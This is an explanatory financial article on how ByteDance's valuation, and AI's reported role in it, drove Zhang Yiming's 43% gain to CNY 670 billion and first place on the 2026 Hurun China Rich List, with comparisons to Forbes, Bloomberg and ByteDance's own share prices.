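# How much of Zhang Yiming's 43% wealth gain in the 2026 Hurun China Rich List came from ByteDance's AI business

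## What did Hurun report about Zhang Yiming in October 2026?

On October 27, 2026, the Hurun Research Institute, which has ranked China's richest people every year since 1999, estimated Zhang Yiming's fortune at CNY 670 billion (about $100 billion), 43% more than a year earlier. That made him the richest person in China. Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, attributed nearly all of the increase to AI. Zhang's fortune consists almost entirely of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese technology company he founded, which runs the short-video apps Douyin (in China) and TikTok (abroad) and the AI assistant Doubao. ByteDance's shares do not trade on any stock exchange, so the company's value and Zhang's fortune both have to be estimated.

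Zhang, 43, comes from Longyan, in Fujian province. DoNews' *字节全家桶“杀疯了”，6700亿张一鸣重回中国首富* recounts his uneven career before ByteDance. After graduating in 2005, he formed a team to build office-collaboration software, which had no real market in China yet. He worked at the start-up Kuxun and at Microsoft, joined the microblogging service Fanfou in 2008, and co-founded a property-search company a year later. He founded ByteDance in 2012. Its news app, Toutiao, grew fast enough to put him on Hurun's list for the first time in 2016, with CNY 2 billion, which rose to CNY 29 billion a year later. He first topped the list in 2024, having stepped down as chief executive in 2021, as Free Malaysia Today's *Founder of TikTok owner ByteDance jumps to top of China’s rich list* (2024) noted. He still owns a little over 20% of the company by Hurun's count, so he gains more than any other individual when its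 value rises.

Hoogewerf, whose Chinese name is Hu Run, is Hurun's chairman and chief researcher. The China list is the best known of Hurun's many rankings. For the 2026 list, Hurun set the minimum fortune at CNY 5 billion (US$740 million) and measured every fortune as of September 1, 2026. According to a Securities Times report carried by 凤凰网's *胡润百富榜* (2026), AI fortunes kept growing between that date and publication, and so did Zhang's. The CNY 670 billion excludes his later gain, and the report gives no amount for it.

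### The number, in yuan and in dollars

Yicai's *ByteDance’s Zhang Regains Crown as China’s Richest Man on Hurun List* (2026) gives the most exact figures, reporting that Zhang's fortune rose by CNY 200 billion, or 42.6%, to CNY 670 billion. His gain was the largest on the list, followed by the CNY 112 billion that Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei of the industrial group Hengli added between them. Zhang's total is also the largest Hurun has recorded for anyone at the top of the list. The bottled-water founder Zhong Shanshan set the previous record of CNY 530 billion a year earlier, as Xu reported in *Bottled Water Tycoon Zhong Shanshan Overtakes Zhang Yiming* (2025). Zhong's fortune has since shrunk, and he is now second.

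News outlets reported Zhang's CNY 670 billion as different dollar amounts. EconoTimes' *Zhang Yiming Tops Hurun’s 2026 China Rich List at US$99.7 Billion* (2026) gives $99.7 billion, the Associated Press $100 billion, and Yicai $100.5 billion. The differences come from rounding and the exchange rate. EconoTimes' figure implies a rate of about 6.72 yuan to the dollar, while Yicai's implies 6.67, the rate it uses throughout its article. The $99.7 billion is probably closest to Hurun's own conversion, since a rate of 6.72 also turns the CNY 5 billion cut-off into Hurun's US$740 million. The Associated Press figure looks like the same number, rounded.

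The article *AI fuels Chinese tech executives’ climb in wealth rankings* (Liu, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, gives an outlying figure of $94 billion for the CNY 670 billion. That implies 7.13 yuan to the dollar, the rate behind Hurun's dollar figures for 2025, so Liu seems to have used an old exchange rate.

The exchange rate also affects the growth figure. Hurun calculates yearly changes in yuan, including Zhang's 43% gain. Its dollar figure for him in 2025 was $65.9 billion, according to Caproasia's *Hurun China Rich List 2025* (2025), so the rise to $99.7 billion is 51% in dollars. The extra eight points come from the exchange rate, not ByteDance, because the yuan gained about 6% against the dollar between the two lists and that compounds with the 43%. Working backwards from "$100 billion, up 43%" gives about $70 billion for 2025, a number Hurun never published. Yuan figures are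 therefore better for measuring change over time.

Two other 2026 estimates of Zhang's wealth are easy to confuse with this one. The Standard's *Elon Musk secures worlds richest title in Hurun Global Rich List 2026* (2026) reported that Hurun's separate Global Rich List had him at $79 billion, up 32% and 25th in the world. Bloomberg's own billionaires index had him above $105 billion in mid-September and called him Asia's richest person, according to the Global Times reporter Zhang Weilan (2026), in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming’s ascent to Asia’s richest*. Bloomberg's figure and Hurun's China Rich List figure differ by about 5%, which is small for two separate estimates that depend on the value of an unlisted company. This gives some support to Hurun's estimate of his wealth but doesn't show what caused the rise.

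### The rest of the list

Zhang's gain came in a good year for AI fortunes. The 2026 list has a record 1,529 people, 95 more than in 2025, with a combined CNY 32 trillion. Hurun counts about 160 of them, roughly one in ten, as having made their money from AI. According to the Securities Times report on 凤凰网, the lists up to 2019 had no one whose main business was AI. The highest new entrant was Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, who came seventh with CNY 280 billion. Chen Tianshi of the AI chipmaker Cambricon reached the top ten for the first time. The ten people who gained most took 56% of the list's CNY 2.1 trillion increase, and Zhang's CNY 200 billion gain equals nearly a tenth of that increase, while more than 900 people saw their fortunes shrink or stay the same. It is unclear whether Zhang is among the 160, because Hurun has a separate category for social media, with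 1.2% of the list, and a fortune built on Douyin and TikTok could fit either.

### "Almost all of it on the back of AI"

The key phrase, "almost all of it on the back of AI," comes from a statement Hoogewerf made in English. In the Associated Press report that Fortune (2026) published, it directly follows two figures, Zhang's total of $100 billion and his 43% rise. Hoogewerf added that Doubao is China's most used AI assistant.

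Grammatically, "it" could refer to the $100 billion or the 43%. EconoTimes took it to mean the increase, which is the only reading that makes sense. Zhang was already worth CNY 350 billion when he first topped the list in 2024. Hurun's explanation then was ByteDance's worldwide revenue, which had grown 30% in the previous year to $110 billion, as Free Malaysia Today reported. Zhang had most of his fortune before anyone at Hurun credited it to AI in these terms, so the claim to examine is about the CNY 200 billion he gained between the 2025 and 2026 lists.

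Hurun also put out a release in Chinese, and its account of Zhang is fuller and noticeably more careful. The text is available in 新浪财经's *张一鸣以6700亿元刷新中国首富财富纪录！《2026胡润百富榜》重磅发布！* (2026), a repost on the finance pages of the portal Sina. In it Hoogewerf makes these points, in this order:

- Zhang's wealth comes almost entirely from ByteDance.
- With Douyin, TikTok and Doubao, ByteDance has become one of the most valuable technology companies in the world.
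- Progress in the AI business has led the market to reassess the company, and its valuation has kept climbing, to CNY 3.3 trillion.
- Zhang holds a little over 20%.

The Chinese text also uses "almost all" (几乎全部), but it says that almost all of Zhang's *fortune* comes from *ByteDance*, which nobody disputes. The English statement says that almost all of the *gain* comes from *AI*. Hoogewerf may have meant both, or the English may be a condensed version of the Chinese in which "almost all" was shifted from one claim to the other. The wording doesn't settle which. The two versions don't contradict each other, but the English claim is much stronger. The Chinese release gives AI as the reason the valuation rose further, and a one-line version elsewhere in the release says Zhang's gain is "thanks to" (得益于) AI progress that pushed the valuation higher. Neither passage says how much of the increase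 came from AI.

Even in English, Hurun's account included more than AI. EconoTimes reports that the institute cited revenue from Douyin and TikTok alongside Doubao when describing ByteDance's performance. Neither of Hoogewerf's statements divides the CNY 200 billion between businesses, so "almost all" is best treated as the informed judgment of someone who values Chinese companies for a living, not as a measurement.

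### A claim about a valuation

In both languages, Hoogewerf was explaining ByteDance's valuation, an estimate of what the whole company is worth. He did not claim that Doubao or any other AI product earned CNY 200 billion for Zhang or ByteDance. Zhang's fortune on the list is very nearly his stake multiplied by the valuation. (CNY 670 billion divided by CNY 3.3 trillion is 20.3%, which fits the "little over 20%".) If his stake stays the same, his fortune rises by the same percentage as the valuation.

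A company's valuation can rise because it earns more or because investors will pay more for each yuan of earnings, usually because they expect faster growth later. The second kind of increase is called a re-rating, and "led the market to reassess the company" is a fair description of one. A re-rating doesn't require AI profits and can happen even while profits fall, as seems to have happened at ByteDance in 2026. 巴九灵 (2026), in *张一鸣再成首富背后，是中国互联网进入“字节时间”*, cites a report by the technology news site The Information that ByteDance's revenue grew 30% in the first half of the year, to about $120 billion, while its profit fell, to $20 billion. These are a news outlet's figures for a private company, so they deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, higher profit in those months cannot explain the higher valuation.

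ByteDance's CNY 3.3 trillion valuation is itself an estimate. Hoogewerf compared it directly with Tencent's CNY 3.2 trillion, but Tencent's figure comes from daily trading on a stock exchange. EconoTimes notes that Hurun values private companies by comparing them with listed ones in the same industry. So "the market" that reassessed ByteDance is either the small group of investors who trade its shares privately, the stock market investors who value other companies, or both.

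If almost all of the gain came from AI, as the English claim has it, then Douyin, TikTok and the rest of ByteDance's older business gained very little value in a year when the company's revenue was growing by something like 30%. If Zhang's stake stayed at 20.3% and his other assets are too small to matter, a gain of CNY 200 billion means that ByteDance's valuation rose by about CNY 985 billion, from roughly CNY 2.3 trillion to CNY 3.3 trillion. If "almost all" means nine tenths, AI would account for close to CNY 890 billion of that rise, or about $130 billion, which is more than twice the value that Hurun puts on all of DeepSeek (a little over $50 billion). Everything else that ByteDance owns would have added only about CNY 100 billion, or some 4% of the 2025 valuation. None of these derived numbers is Hurun's, and nine tenths is a guess at what Hoogewerf meant, but any reasonable reading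 of "almost all" gives a similar result.

That is a strong claim, and whether it's plausible depends partly on what counts as AI. ByteDance has always relied on algorithms that learn what each viewer likes and use that to choose the next video. If those count, almost everything the company has earned came "on the back of AI", and the statement would have been just as true in 2024, when Hurun talked about revenue instead. The statement is about what changed in the past year only if AI means something narrower. Hoogewerf's mention of Doubao suggests he meant the assistant and the newer products and models around it.

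The attribution holds only if three things are true. First, ByteDance's valuation rose by about as much as Hurun thinks, which can be checked against what investors actually paid for its shares. Second, little of that rise came from growth in the older businesses or from a general increase in what investors pay for technology companies. Third, buyers accepted a higher price because of ByteDance's AI, even though it had not yet led to higher profit.

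## How does Hurun value a stake in a company that is not listed?

Hurun estimates the value of the whole company and multiplies it by the person's stake. For a listed company, Hurun bases the value on the share price on September 1, the snapshot date. ByteDance is not listed, so Hurun has to judge its value, and most of Zhang's CNY 200 billion gain comes from a change in that judgment.

The calculation has five steps:

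1. Find out which companies the person owns shares in, and how much of each.
2. Estimate the value of each company on the snapshot date.
3. Multiply each valuation by the person's stake.
4. Add any other assets.
5. Convert the total from yuan into dollars.

AP's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming reclaims top spot in China’s rich list* (2026) reports that Hurun checks its information with entrepreneurs, regulators and industry experts, and acknowledges that the results have limitations. One limitation, according to EconoTimes, is that Hurun may miss or undervalue owners whose holdings are hard to identify. This weakness in the first step matters little for Zhang, since nobody disputes that his fortune is in ByteDance. The doubt in his case is about the second step.

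Hurun also has to decide whether an unlisted company can be valued at all. It left Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, off the 2025 list. Hurun's Chinese release says this was mainly because he had said he would not commercialise the company. He came seventh a year later, after DeepSeek's valuation had soared.

Fortunes in listed companies can swing just as far, but the market sets their value. The robot maker Unitree went public in August 2026, and its founder, Wang Xingxing, was briefly worth more than CNY 130 billion. By the snapshot date, his fortune had fallen to CNY 69.5 billion, according to the Securities Times. Investors made that correction within weeks, but ByteDance's shares don't trade daily, so Hurun's valuation of the company can stay the same for months.

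### Peers and multiples

EconoTimes gives the most specific account of the second step: Hurun applies the price-to-earnings ratio of a private company's listed peers. That ratio is a multiple, a company's valuation divided by its yearly profit. (Some multiples use revenue instead.)

If a private company earns CNY 10 billion a year and similar listed companies trade at 20 times their profit, the method values the company at CNY 200 billion and a 20% stake at CNY 40 billion. If investors then start paying 30 times profit for the listed companies (a re-rating), the valuation rises to CNY 300 billion and the stake to CNY 60 billion, even though the private company's profit hasn't changed. The stake would also be worth CNY 60 billion if profit grew 50% and the multiple stayed at 20, so you can't tell from the size of a gain on the list whether it came from a re-rating or from profit growth.

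Under this method, an AI business that loses money lowers the company's valuation unless it raises profit elsewhere in the company (by selling more advertising, say) or leads the valuer to use a higher multiple. If the company in the example spends CNY 2 billion of its yearly profit on AI, its profit falls to CNY 8 billion and its valuation, at 20 times profit, falls by CNY 40 billion.

It isn't certain that Hurun valued ByteDance this way. For the China 500, its ranking of companies, the Hurun Research Institute wrote in 2024 that it valued unlisted firms "with reference to similar-sized listed companies from the same industry". That supports EconoTimes on the use of peers but doesn't mention price-to-earnings ratios. Slkor's *Hurun China 500 Most Valuable Private Companies 2024* (2025), a repost on a chip company's blog, gives a fuller description of the same ranking, in which Hurun could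 use either the latest funding round or the valuations of listed peers. Slkor is a weak source, and the China 500 is a different list, but the funding-round option matters a lot here because a round shows what investors paid for a company's shares, whatever its profit was.

The 2026 figure is hard to reach with the peer method. ByteDance has few peers of similar size. 巴九灵 puts its revenue almost level with Meta's, and the obvious Chinese peer is Tencent, which Hurun itself set beside ByteDance. But Tencent's valuation fell. Its founder, Pony Ma, lost CNY 119 billion, about a quarter of his fortune. Hurun said in the Securities Times report that Tencent's main businesses were sound but Hong Kong share valuations had pulled back, which means the multiple fell. If Hurun had applied a multiple a quarter lower to ByteDance, the company's profit would have had to nearly double to give a valuation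 43% higher, but news reports say its profit fell in the first half of 2026.

The simplest explanation for Hurun's valuation is that it followed the prices investors were paying for ByteDance's shares, though it may have used American peers or 2025 profits instead. Following share prices would also fit Hoogewerf's remark that the market had reassessed the company. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and Hurun has not stated it. If it is right, the valuation has a firmer basis than a guess about peers. But a share price covers the whole company, so Hoogewerf would still have had to judge how much of the increase was due to AI.

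Hurun separately valued the brand of Doubao, one of ByteDance's AI products, at CNY 8.5 billion in its list of the most valuable Chinese brands, released a week before the snapshot date, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-generated content emerges as industry on China brands list* (2026). That is less than 1% of the rise in ByteDance's valuation, but the comparison isn't a fair test of Hoogewerf's claim. A brand value estimates what a name is worth to a business, and it excludes most of what investors might pay for in ByteDance's AI (models, engineers, computing capacity, future sales).

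### Zhang's stake

Zhang's implied stake of 20.3% is his fortune divided by ByteDance's valuation, and both figures are rounded. If the fortune is between CNY 665 billion and CNY 675 billion, and the valuation between CNY 3.25 trillion and CNY 3.35 trillion, the stake is between 19.9% and 20.8%. Hurun says it is above 20%, which narrows the range to between 20% and 20.8%.

This calculation assumes that Zhang's other assets are negligible and that Hurun applied no discount for the difficulty of selling unlisted shares. The second assumption is less safe because Hurun's Chinese phrase for the stake, 20%多, could mean 22%, and a 22% stake discounted by about 8% would also come to CNY 670 billion. With or without a discount, his fortune on the list is about a fifth of the valuation.

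Each $10 billion added to ByteDance's valuation adds about $2 billion to Zhang's fortune. A 10% error in the valuation, roughly $49 billion, would change his fortune by about $10 billion. His rank is much less sensitive to such errors, because the valuation would have to be more than 60% too high for Zhong Shanshan, who has CNY 410 billion, to match him.

### What was ByteDance worth in 2025?

The CNY 2.3 trillion valuation of ByteDance for 2025 is inferred from Zhang's fortune that year, which Xu reported as CNY 470 billion. Xu gave no valuation for the company, so the inference depends on Zhang's stake having also been 20.3% in 2025. The valuation comes to $326 billion at the exchange rate Xu's article used, 7.09 yuan to the dollar.

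Hurun valued ByteDance in 2025 for a different list, the Global Unicorn Index, which ranks private companies founded after 2000 and worth more than $1 billion. The index published on June 25, 2026 valued ByteDance at CNY 3.3 trillion ($485 billion), up 60% in a year (Dou, 2026, *China’s ByteDance, Ant Group, Shein Rank Among Top 10*). That implies a 2025 value of about CNY 2.06 trillion if the 60% refers to yuan, or $303 billion (around CNY 2.15 trillion) if it refers to dollars. Both numbers are lower than the CNY 2.3 trillion implied by the rich list.

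There are two ways to reconcile them. Hurun may have raised its valuation by around a tenth between the 2025 index and that year's rich list, in which case Zhang's stake could have stayed the same. Or it may have used CNY 2.06 trillion for both lists, which would put his stake at 22.8% in 2025. ByteDance's valuation would then have risen by the full 60%, and Zhang would have gained only 43% because his share of the company shrank, either through sales or because ByteDance issued new shares. The first explanation seems more likely, since it only requires Hurun to have updated an estimate during a good year for technology companies. But the published figures don't rule out the second, which would increase the rise in valuation to be explained by AI from about CNY 985 billion to CNY 1.24 trillion.

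Hurun's Global Rich List, which falls between the two China lists, put Zhang's wealth at CNY 550 billion in mid-January 2026, according to the Hong Kong financial news site Finet (2026). The implied valuations in the table assume a constant stake of 20.3%.

| Date | Hurun list | Zhang's fortune | ByteDance's valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1, 2025 | China Rich List 2025 | CNY 470 billion | CNY 2.3 trillion (implied) |
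| Mid-January 2026 | Global Rich List 2026 | CNY 550 billion | CNY 2.7 trillion (implied) |
| June 25, 2026 (publication) | Global Unicorn Index 2026 | not covered | CNY 3.3 trillion (published) |
| September 1, 2026 | China Rich List 2026 | CNY 670 billion | CNY 3.3 trillion (published) |

On these figures, Zhang gained CNY 80 billion between September and January. The other CNY 120 billion came afterwards, and Hurun had already reached the valuation behind it by late June. The rich list in September has the same figure, which suggests that Hurun reused its June estimate, though a fresh estimate could have rounded to the same number. Events at ByteDance after June are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 43%, and the evidence for Hoogewerf's claim has to come mainly from the ten months to the end of June.

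### The gain in dollars

To get Zhang's gain in dollars, growth in yuan has to be multiplied by the change in the exchange rate. The Shanghai Municipal Government's conversion of Doubao's brand value, published the day before the snapshot date, implies 6.75 yuan to the dollar, against Xu's 7.09 a year earlier:

(670 / 470) × (7.09 / 6.75) = 1.50

That is a gain of about 50%, close to the 51% calculated from Hurun's own dollar figures. The currency effect alone raised Hurun's dollar figure for the list's minimum fortune of CNY 5 billion from US$700 million in 2025 to US$740 million in 2026.

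Investors usually quote ByteDance's valuation in dollars. The implied dollar valuation rose from $326 billion to about $489 billion, so a comparison of Hurun's figures with dollar share prices should show an increase of around 50%, not 43%.

### Forbes and Bloomberg

Forbes and Bloomberg also have to value Zhang's unlisted ByteDance shares, and their estimates show how much room there is for judgment. In January 2026 Forbes put Zhang's wealth at $69.3 billion, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tops Forbes China Rich List as AI newcomer debuts* (2026). The Standard also reported that Hurun's Global Rich List put it at $79 billion that month, 14% more. Given Zhang's 20.3% stake, Forbes' figure implies a valuation of $341 billion for ByteDance and Hurun's implies $389 billion.

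Forbes may have started from a lower valuation or a smaller stake, or it may have applied a discount because the shares are hard to sell. A 12% discount would explain the whole difference, but we can't tell from the totals alone whether Forbes applied one. Small choices like these could decide who ranked first in January, when Forbes had Zhang only $1.3 billion ahead of Zhong. Valuing ByteDance 2% lower would have put Zhong back in first place.

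By September the estimates were closer, and Bloomberg's was now higher. Its mid-September figure of more than $105 billion implies a valuation of at least $517 billion at the same stake, compared with about $490 billion for Hurun. If Bloomberg discounts shares that can't readily be sold, its starting valuation must be higher still. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since Hurun says Zhang's fortune kept growing after September 1.

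All three publishers probably rely on the same few share deals and the same news reports about ByteDance's finances. If so, their similar totals are good evidence that Hurun interpreted those sources in a normal way, but much weaker evidence that ByteDance would be valued at CNY 3.3 trillion if its shares traded publicly.

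## How did Zhang return to first place after coming second in 2025?

Zhang overtook Zhong Shanshan, the founder of China's biggest bottled-water producer, Nongfu Spring. Between the 2025 and 2026 lists, Zhang's fortune grew by CNY 200 billion, while Zhong's shrank by CNY 120 billion. Either change alone would have put Zhang first by September 2026.

| Hurun China Rich List | Zhang | Zhong | Zhang's lead |
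| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | CNY 350 billion (1st) | CNY 340 billion (2nd) | CNY 10 billion |
| 2025 | CNY 470 billion (2nd) | CNY 530 billion (1st) | −CNY 60 billion |
| 2026 | CNY 670 billion (1st) | CNY 410 billion (2nd) | CNY 260 billion |

The 2024 fortunes are the 2025 ones minus the gains Xu reported for that year. Hurun measured the fortunes on the 2025 list on September 1 (Yicai Global, 2025), so the last two rows are exactly a year apart.

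Zhang had also come second in 2021, with $52.8 billion to Zhong's $60.5 billion, after his fortune tripled in a year, according to Fortune (2021). Hoogewerf predicted then that Zhang could be first by 2022. Instead, ByteDance's valuation dropped and Zhang's fortune fell 28% to $35 billion, as Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported. Zhang reached first place in 2024 with $49.3 billion, according to ABC News' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming tops China's rich list* (2024). This was less than he had in 2021, but Zhong had lost more since then.

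The tripling and the 28% fall both came before ChatGPT's launch in late November 2022, which set off the current AI boom. A 43% rise is therefore not unusual for Zhang, and its size alone is not evidence that AI caused it.

### Zhong's gain and loss

Zhong started from a low point, as Nongfu's shares fell by as much as 12.9% on August 28, 2024, to their lowest since the company's listing in 2020. Bloomberg (2024) attributed the fall to the slowest half-year profit growth in four years, during a price war and a wave of online criticism of the company and its founder. Hurun published its list two months later, with Zhang CNY 10 billion ahead of Zhong. About 80% of Zhong's fortune now comes from Nongfu, according to the Securities Times. If the proportion was similar in 2024, a rise of about 4% in Nongfu's shares would have closed the gap.

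zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Nongfu's share price rose 90% in 2025 as the Hong Kong market rebounded. Sales of its red-capped water and newer drinks such as Oriental Leaf tea also helped. Zhong's other large holding, the vaccine and diagnostics maker Wantai Biological Pharmacy, gained on hopes for a new HPV vaccine. Zhong's fortune grew 56% in the year to September 2025, while Zhang's grew 34%. Zhang therefore lost first place even though ByteDance's valuation rose, which Hurun attributed to AI.

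Hurun's explanation of Zhong's loss in 2026 is harder to accept. In its Chinese release, carried by 新浪财经, Hurun attributes the loss to a fall in Wantai's share price. But by zhangxinyue's count, Zhong's whole stake in Wantai was worth only about CNY 52 billion in October 2025. Even if the shares had become worthless, that would explain less than half of the CNY 120 billion loss.

Nongfu's lower share price probably explains Zhong's loss. A week before the snapshot date, the shares were 23% below their 52-week high, according to METROHK's *農夫山泉中期多賺16.6% 不加派息* (2026). If Nongfu makes up 80% of Zhong's CNY 410 billion, his stake was worth about CNY 328 billion in September 2026, CNY 124 billion less than the CNY 452 billion zhangxinyue had estimated the previous October. That drop would cover the entire loss, though the estimate could easily be CNY 20 billion too high or too low, because the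 80% is a round number and share prices may have changed between September and October. Some of the drop comes from the exchange rate, because Nongfu's shares trade in Hong Kong dollars, which lost value against the yuan during the year.

Nongfu's revenue rose 16.0% and its profit 16.6% in the first half of 2026, and tea overtook water as its largest source of revenue, according to 李 (2026), *农夫山泉上半年营收同比增16%，净利润88.9亿超预期，茶饮料成增长引擎*. Investors were paying less for each yuan of Nongfu's profit, while they seem to have been paying more for each yuan of ByteDance's. These opposite changes in valuation were the main reason the two fortunes diverged, and in those six months each fortune moved in the opposite direction from its company's profit.

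According to 凤凰网, Hoogewerf called the year's big losses a rational pullback after the rapid rises of 2025. That fits the numbers quite well. Lei Jun, founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, gained CNY 196 billion in 2025 and lost CNY 157 billion in 2026. Zhong gained CNY 190 billion and lost CNY 120 billion, and Tencent's Pony Ma gained CNY 150 billion and lost CNY 119 billion. Zhang gained in both years. The other three own shares in listed companies, which had been rising with the market. The main indexes in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong all rose by 40% to 50% in the year before the 2025 list. Zhang's shares are unlisted, so a general rise or fall in the market affects their value more slowly, if at all.

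### Would Zhang have come first without the gain?

If Zhang's fortune had not grown after September 2025, he would still have had CNY 470 billion a year later, CNY 60 billion more than Zhong. He could have lost up to 12% of that CNY 470 billion and still come first. Zeng Yuqun, founder of the battery maker CATL, came third with CNY 385 billion.

If Zhong had kept his CNY 530 billion, Zhang would still have finished CNY 140 billion ahead with his CNY 670 billion. To pass Zhong, he would have needed to gain just over CNY 60 billion, less than a third of what he actually gained. Zhang would have stayed second only if neither fortune had changed much.

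Zhang went from CNY 60 billion behind Zhong to CNY 260 billion ahead, because he gained CNY 200 billion while Zhong lost CNY 120 billion. If AI was responsible for nine tenths of Zhang's gain, as in the earlier reading of "almost all", then without AI he would have had CNY 490 billion and a lead of CNY 80 billion. On the September figures, AI could therefore explain most of his lead, but he would still have come first without it.

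This treats the two changes as unrelated, but they may be related. In Fortune's report, Hoogewerf described a "two-speed economy" in which AI, chip and robotics fortunes rose while consumer fortunes fell. If investors sold shares in companies like Nongfu to buy into AI, AI also contributed to Zhong's loss. Hurun's figures don't show whether they did.

### When the lead changed

Zhang regained first place months before the October 2026 list. Finet reported that the Hurun Research Institute's Global Rich List, based on wealth measured on January 15, 2026, ranked him first in China with CNY 550 billion, ahead of Zhong with CNY 515 billion.

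Between September 2025 and January 2026, Zhong lost only CNY 15 billion, while Zhang gained CNY 80 billion. Without that gain, Zhang would still have been CNY 45 billion behind in January, so the rise in ByteDance's valuation took him past Zhong. Zhong lost another CNY 105 billion by September 2026, by which time Zhang would have ranked first even with no gain. Whatever raised ByteDance's valuation in the last months of 2025 therefore better explains the change of rank than anything that happened afterwards.

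Hurun's previous Global Rich List, from March 2025, also ranked Zhang first in China, with CNY 435 billion, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder three times richer than OpenAI's Altman*. Zhong led on only one of the five Hurun lists that ranked both men between October 2024 and October 2026, and Zhang's fortune rose every time.

Like Hurun, Forbes ranked Zhang first in January 2026, but by only $1.3 billion. On February 5 Forbes had Zhong first with $70.1 billion, up $2.5 billion in a day, according to *Chinese billionaires* (Minh Huy, 2026), an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Lao Dong. By February 27 Zhang led again, with $69.3 billion to Zhong's $68.1 billion, according to *5 richest billionaires in China, TikTok owner leads* (Minh Huy, 2026).

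Zhong's fortune then fell to $57.3 billion, according to the Forbes estimate cited in Lao Dong's *5 richest billionaires in China own more than 251 billion USD* (2026), published in July. Forbes' estimate for Zhang was still $69.3 billion, the same as in January, so his lead had grown from $1.3 billion to $12 billion. This is close to a real example of the first counterfactual, in which Zhang gains nothing and still comes first. It also shows how much the listed fortune contributes to changes in rank, since Forbes can update Zhong's wealth every day but seems to have left Zhang's unchanged for half a year.

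### Hurun's explanations, year by year

In 2024, Hurun attributed Zhang's position to ByteDance's revenue growth. In Xu's account of the 2025 list, the reason was progress in AI that had raised the company's valuation. Xu added that Doubao had 157 million monthly users in August 2025. According to the 2026 English statement, "almost all" of the gain came from AI.

Hurun's 2024 explanation was based on ByteDance's revenue, while the later two were based on what people think the company is worth. Hurun stopped citing revenue growth even though, by The Information's figures, revenue was still growing at 30% in the first half of 2026, the same rate Hurun had cited two years earlier. Investors' view of the company may have changed so that revenue growth no longer accounted for its valuation, or Hurun may have chosen the year's biggest business topic, or both.

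The difference in strength between the 2025 and 2026 explanations could be a matter of wording, since "driven by" is the reporter Xu's summary and "almost all" is Hoogewerf's own phrase. Zhang gained CNY 320 billion between the 2024 and 2026 lists, nearly half of his current wealth, and Hurun named AI as the main reason in both 2025 and 2026.

### The 2026 top ten

东方财富网's *超6000亿！胡润百富榜出炉 张一鸣断层领先* (2026) reports that Zhang's lead over Zhong is about as large as the fortune of Li Ka-shing, the Hong Kong property tycoon in ninth place. Zhang's gain for the year nearly equals the tenth-largest fortune. The percentages below for Zeng, He and the Hengli couple are calculated from their reported gains in yuan.

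| Rank | Name | Main business | Fortune (CNY billion) | Change from 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Zhang Yiming | ByteDance | 670 | +43% |
| 2 | Zhong Shanshan | Nongfu Spring (drinks) | 410 | −23% |
| 3 | Zeng Yuqun | CATL (batteries) | 385 | +17% |
| 4 | Pony Ma | Tencent (internet) | 346 | −26% |
| 5 | He Xiangjian and family | Midea (appliances) | 310 | +12% |
| 6 | Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei | Hengli (petrochemicals, ships) | 302 | +59% |
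| 7 | Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek (AI models) | 280 | new |
| 8 | Ding Lei | NetEase (games) | 275 | −14% |
| 9 | Li Ka-shing and son | property and other holdings | 253 | – |
| 10 | Chen Tianshi | Cambricon (AI chips) | 205 | +14% |

Liang and Chen are the two whose fortunes come almost entirely from AI. Hurun put Liang's fortune at CNY 33 billion on its March 2025 global list. His fortune now equals roughly four fifths of Hurun's valuation of DeepSeek, so he must own most of the company. This is why he can have over 40% of Zhang's wealth even though DeepSeek is worth only about a tenth as much as ByteDance. Chen climbed eight places with a gain of just CNY 25 billion, partly because people above him lost wealth, including Lei Jun, who fell from fifth place to outside the top ten.

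Hoogewerf names both men as possible future leaders of the list, and expects China to have three fortunes of CNY 1 trillion within five years. Zhang's fortune would need to grow another 49% to reach that level. Hoogewerf's 2021 forecast for Zhang came true two years late.

Founders of older internet companies lost wealth, including Ma and Ding and, further down the list, Alibaba's Jack Ma (down 12%) and Lei Jun (down 48%). Zhang was the only internet founder in the top ten to gain, so ByteDance's valuation probably rose because of something investors saw in it and not in its Chinese rivals. Possible reasons include AI and revenue growth of around 30%.

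## What prices have investors and ByteDance itself put on the company?

Between August 2025 and November 2026, investors and ByteDance itself valued the company at between $330 billion and more than $600 billion. Some of that range is due to timing, but valuations also varied widely within a single winter. In November 2026, ByteDance offered to buy back shares at a valuation of about $400 billion, well below Hurun's CNY 3.3 trillion (about $491 billion). At the buyback valuation, Zhang's wealth would have grown 16% for the year instead of the 43% Hurun reported.

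### How an unlisted company gets a price

ByteDance has several share prices at any moment. Investors agree on prices when they sell existing shares to each other in secondary sales, ByteDance sets a price when it buys back shares, and investment funds report values for the shares they hold.

A secondary sale is the closest thing to a market price, since both sides have money at stake, but the blocks of shares are tiny compared with the company and the highest bidder sets the price. Bloomberg's *ByteDance’s Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025) describes Bank of China Group Investment's sale of one such block that November. The starting price was roughly $200 million, based on a valuation of $360 billion, and the venture firm Capital Today won at a valuation of $480 billion. Seven institutions took part and the winning bid was nearly $300 million, according to Deep News'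 *Kathy Xu Finally Boards the ByteDance Train* (2025). The auction of about 0.06% of ByteDance therefore added $120 billion to the implied value of the whole company. Deep News also reports that Capital Today's founder, Kathy Xu, had discussed investing in ByteDance years earlier, hesitated over the terms, and regretted it, which gave her a reason to bid high for scarce shares regardless of her view of Doubao.

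In a buyback, shareholders can only accept ByteDance's price or keep their shares. In 2025, ByteDance offered current employees $200.41 a share, which valued the company at more than $330 billion, according to Arab News' *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over $330 billion as revenue grows* (2025). It offered former employees only $180.40 for the same shares, according to CoinCentral's *ByteDance Offers Higher Payouts to Ex-Employees as Valuation Climbs*, a weaker source. In the October 2026 staff buyback, ByteDance paid $241.35 a share to both current staff and people who had recently left because of reorganisations, 凤凰网 reported.

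ByteDance also limits how much its staff can sell. For options granted as part of regular pay, an employee can initially offer half of each batch that has vested (become fully theirs), and another 10% for each year after that. Most employees have no other easy way to sell their holdings, so even a low price will attract sellers. As the buyer, ByteDance has a reason to keep the price down, but it also uses the shares to retain staff, so it can't let the price look too low.

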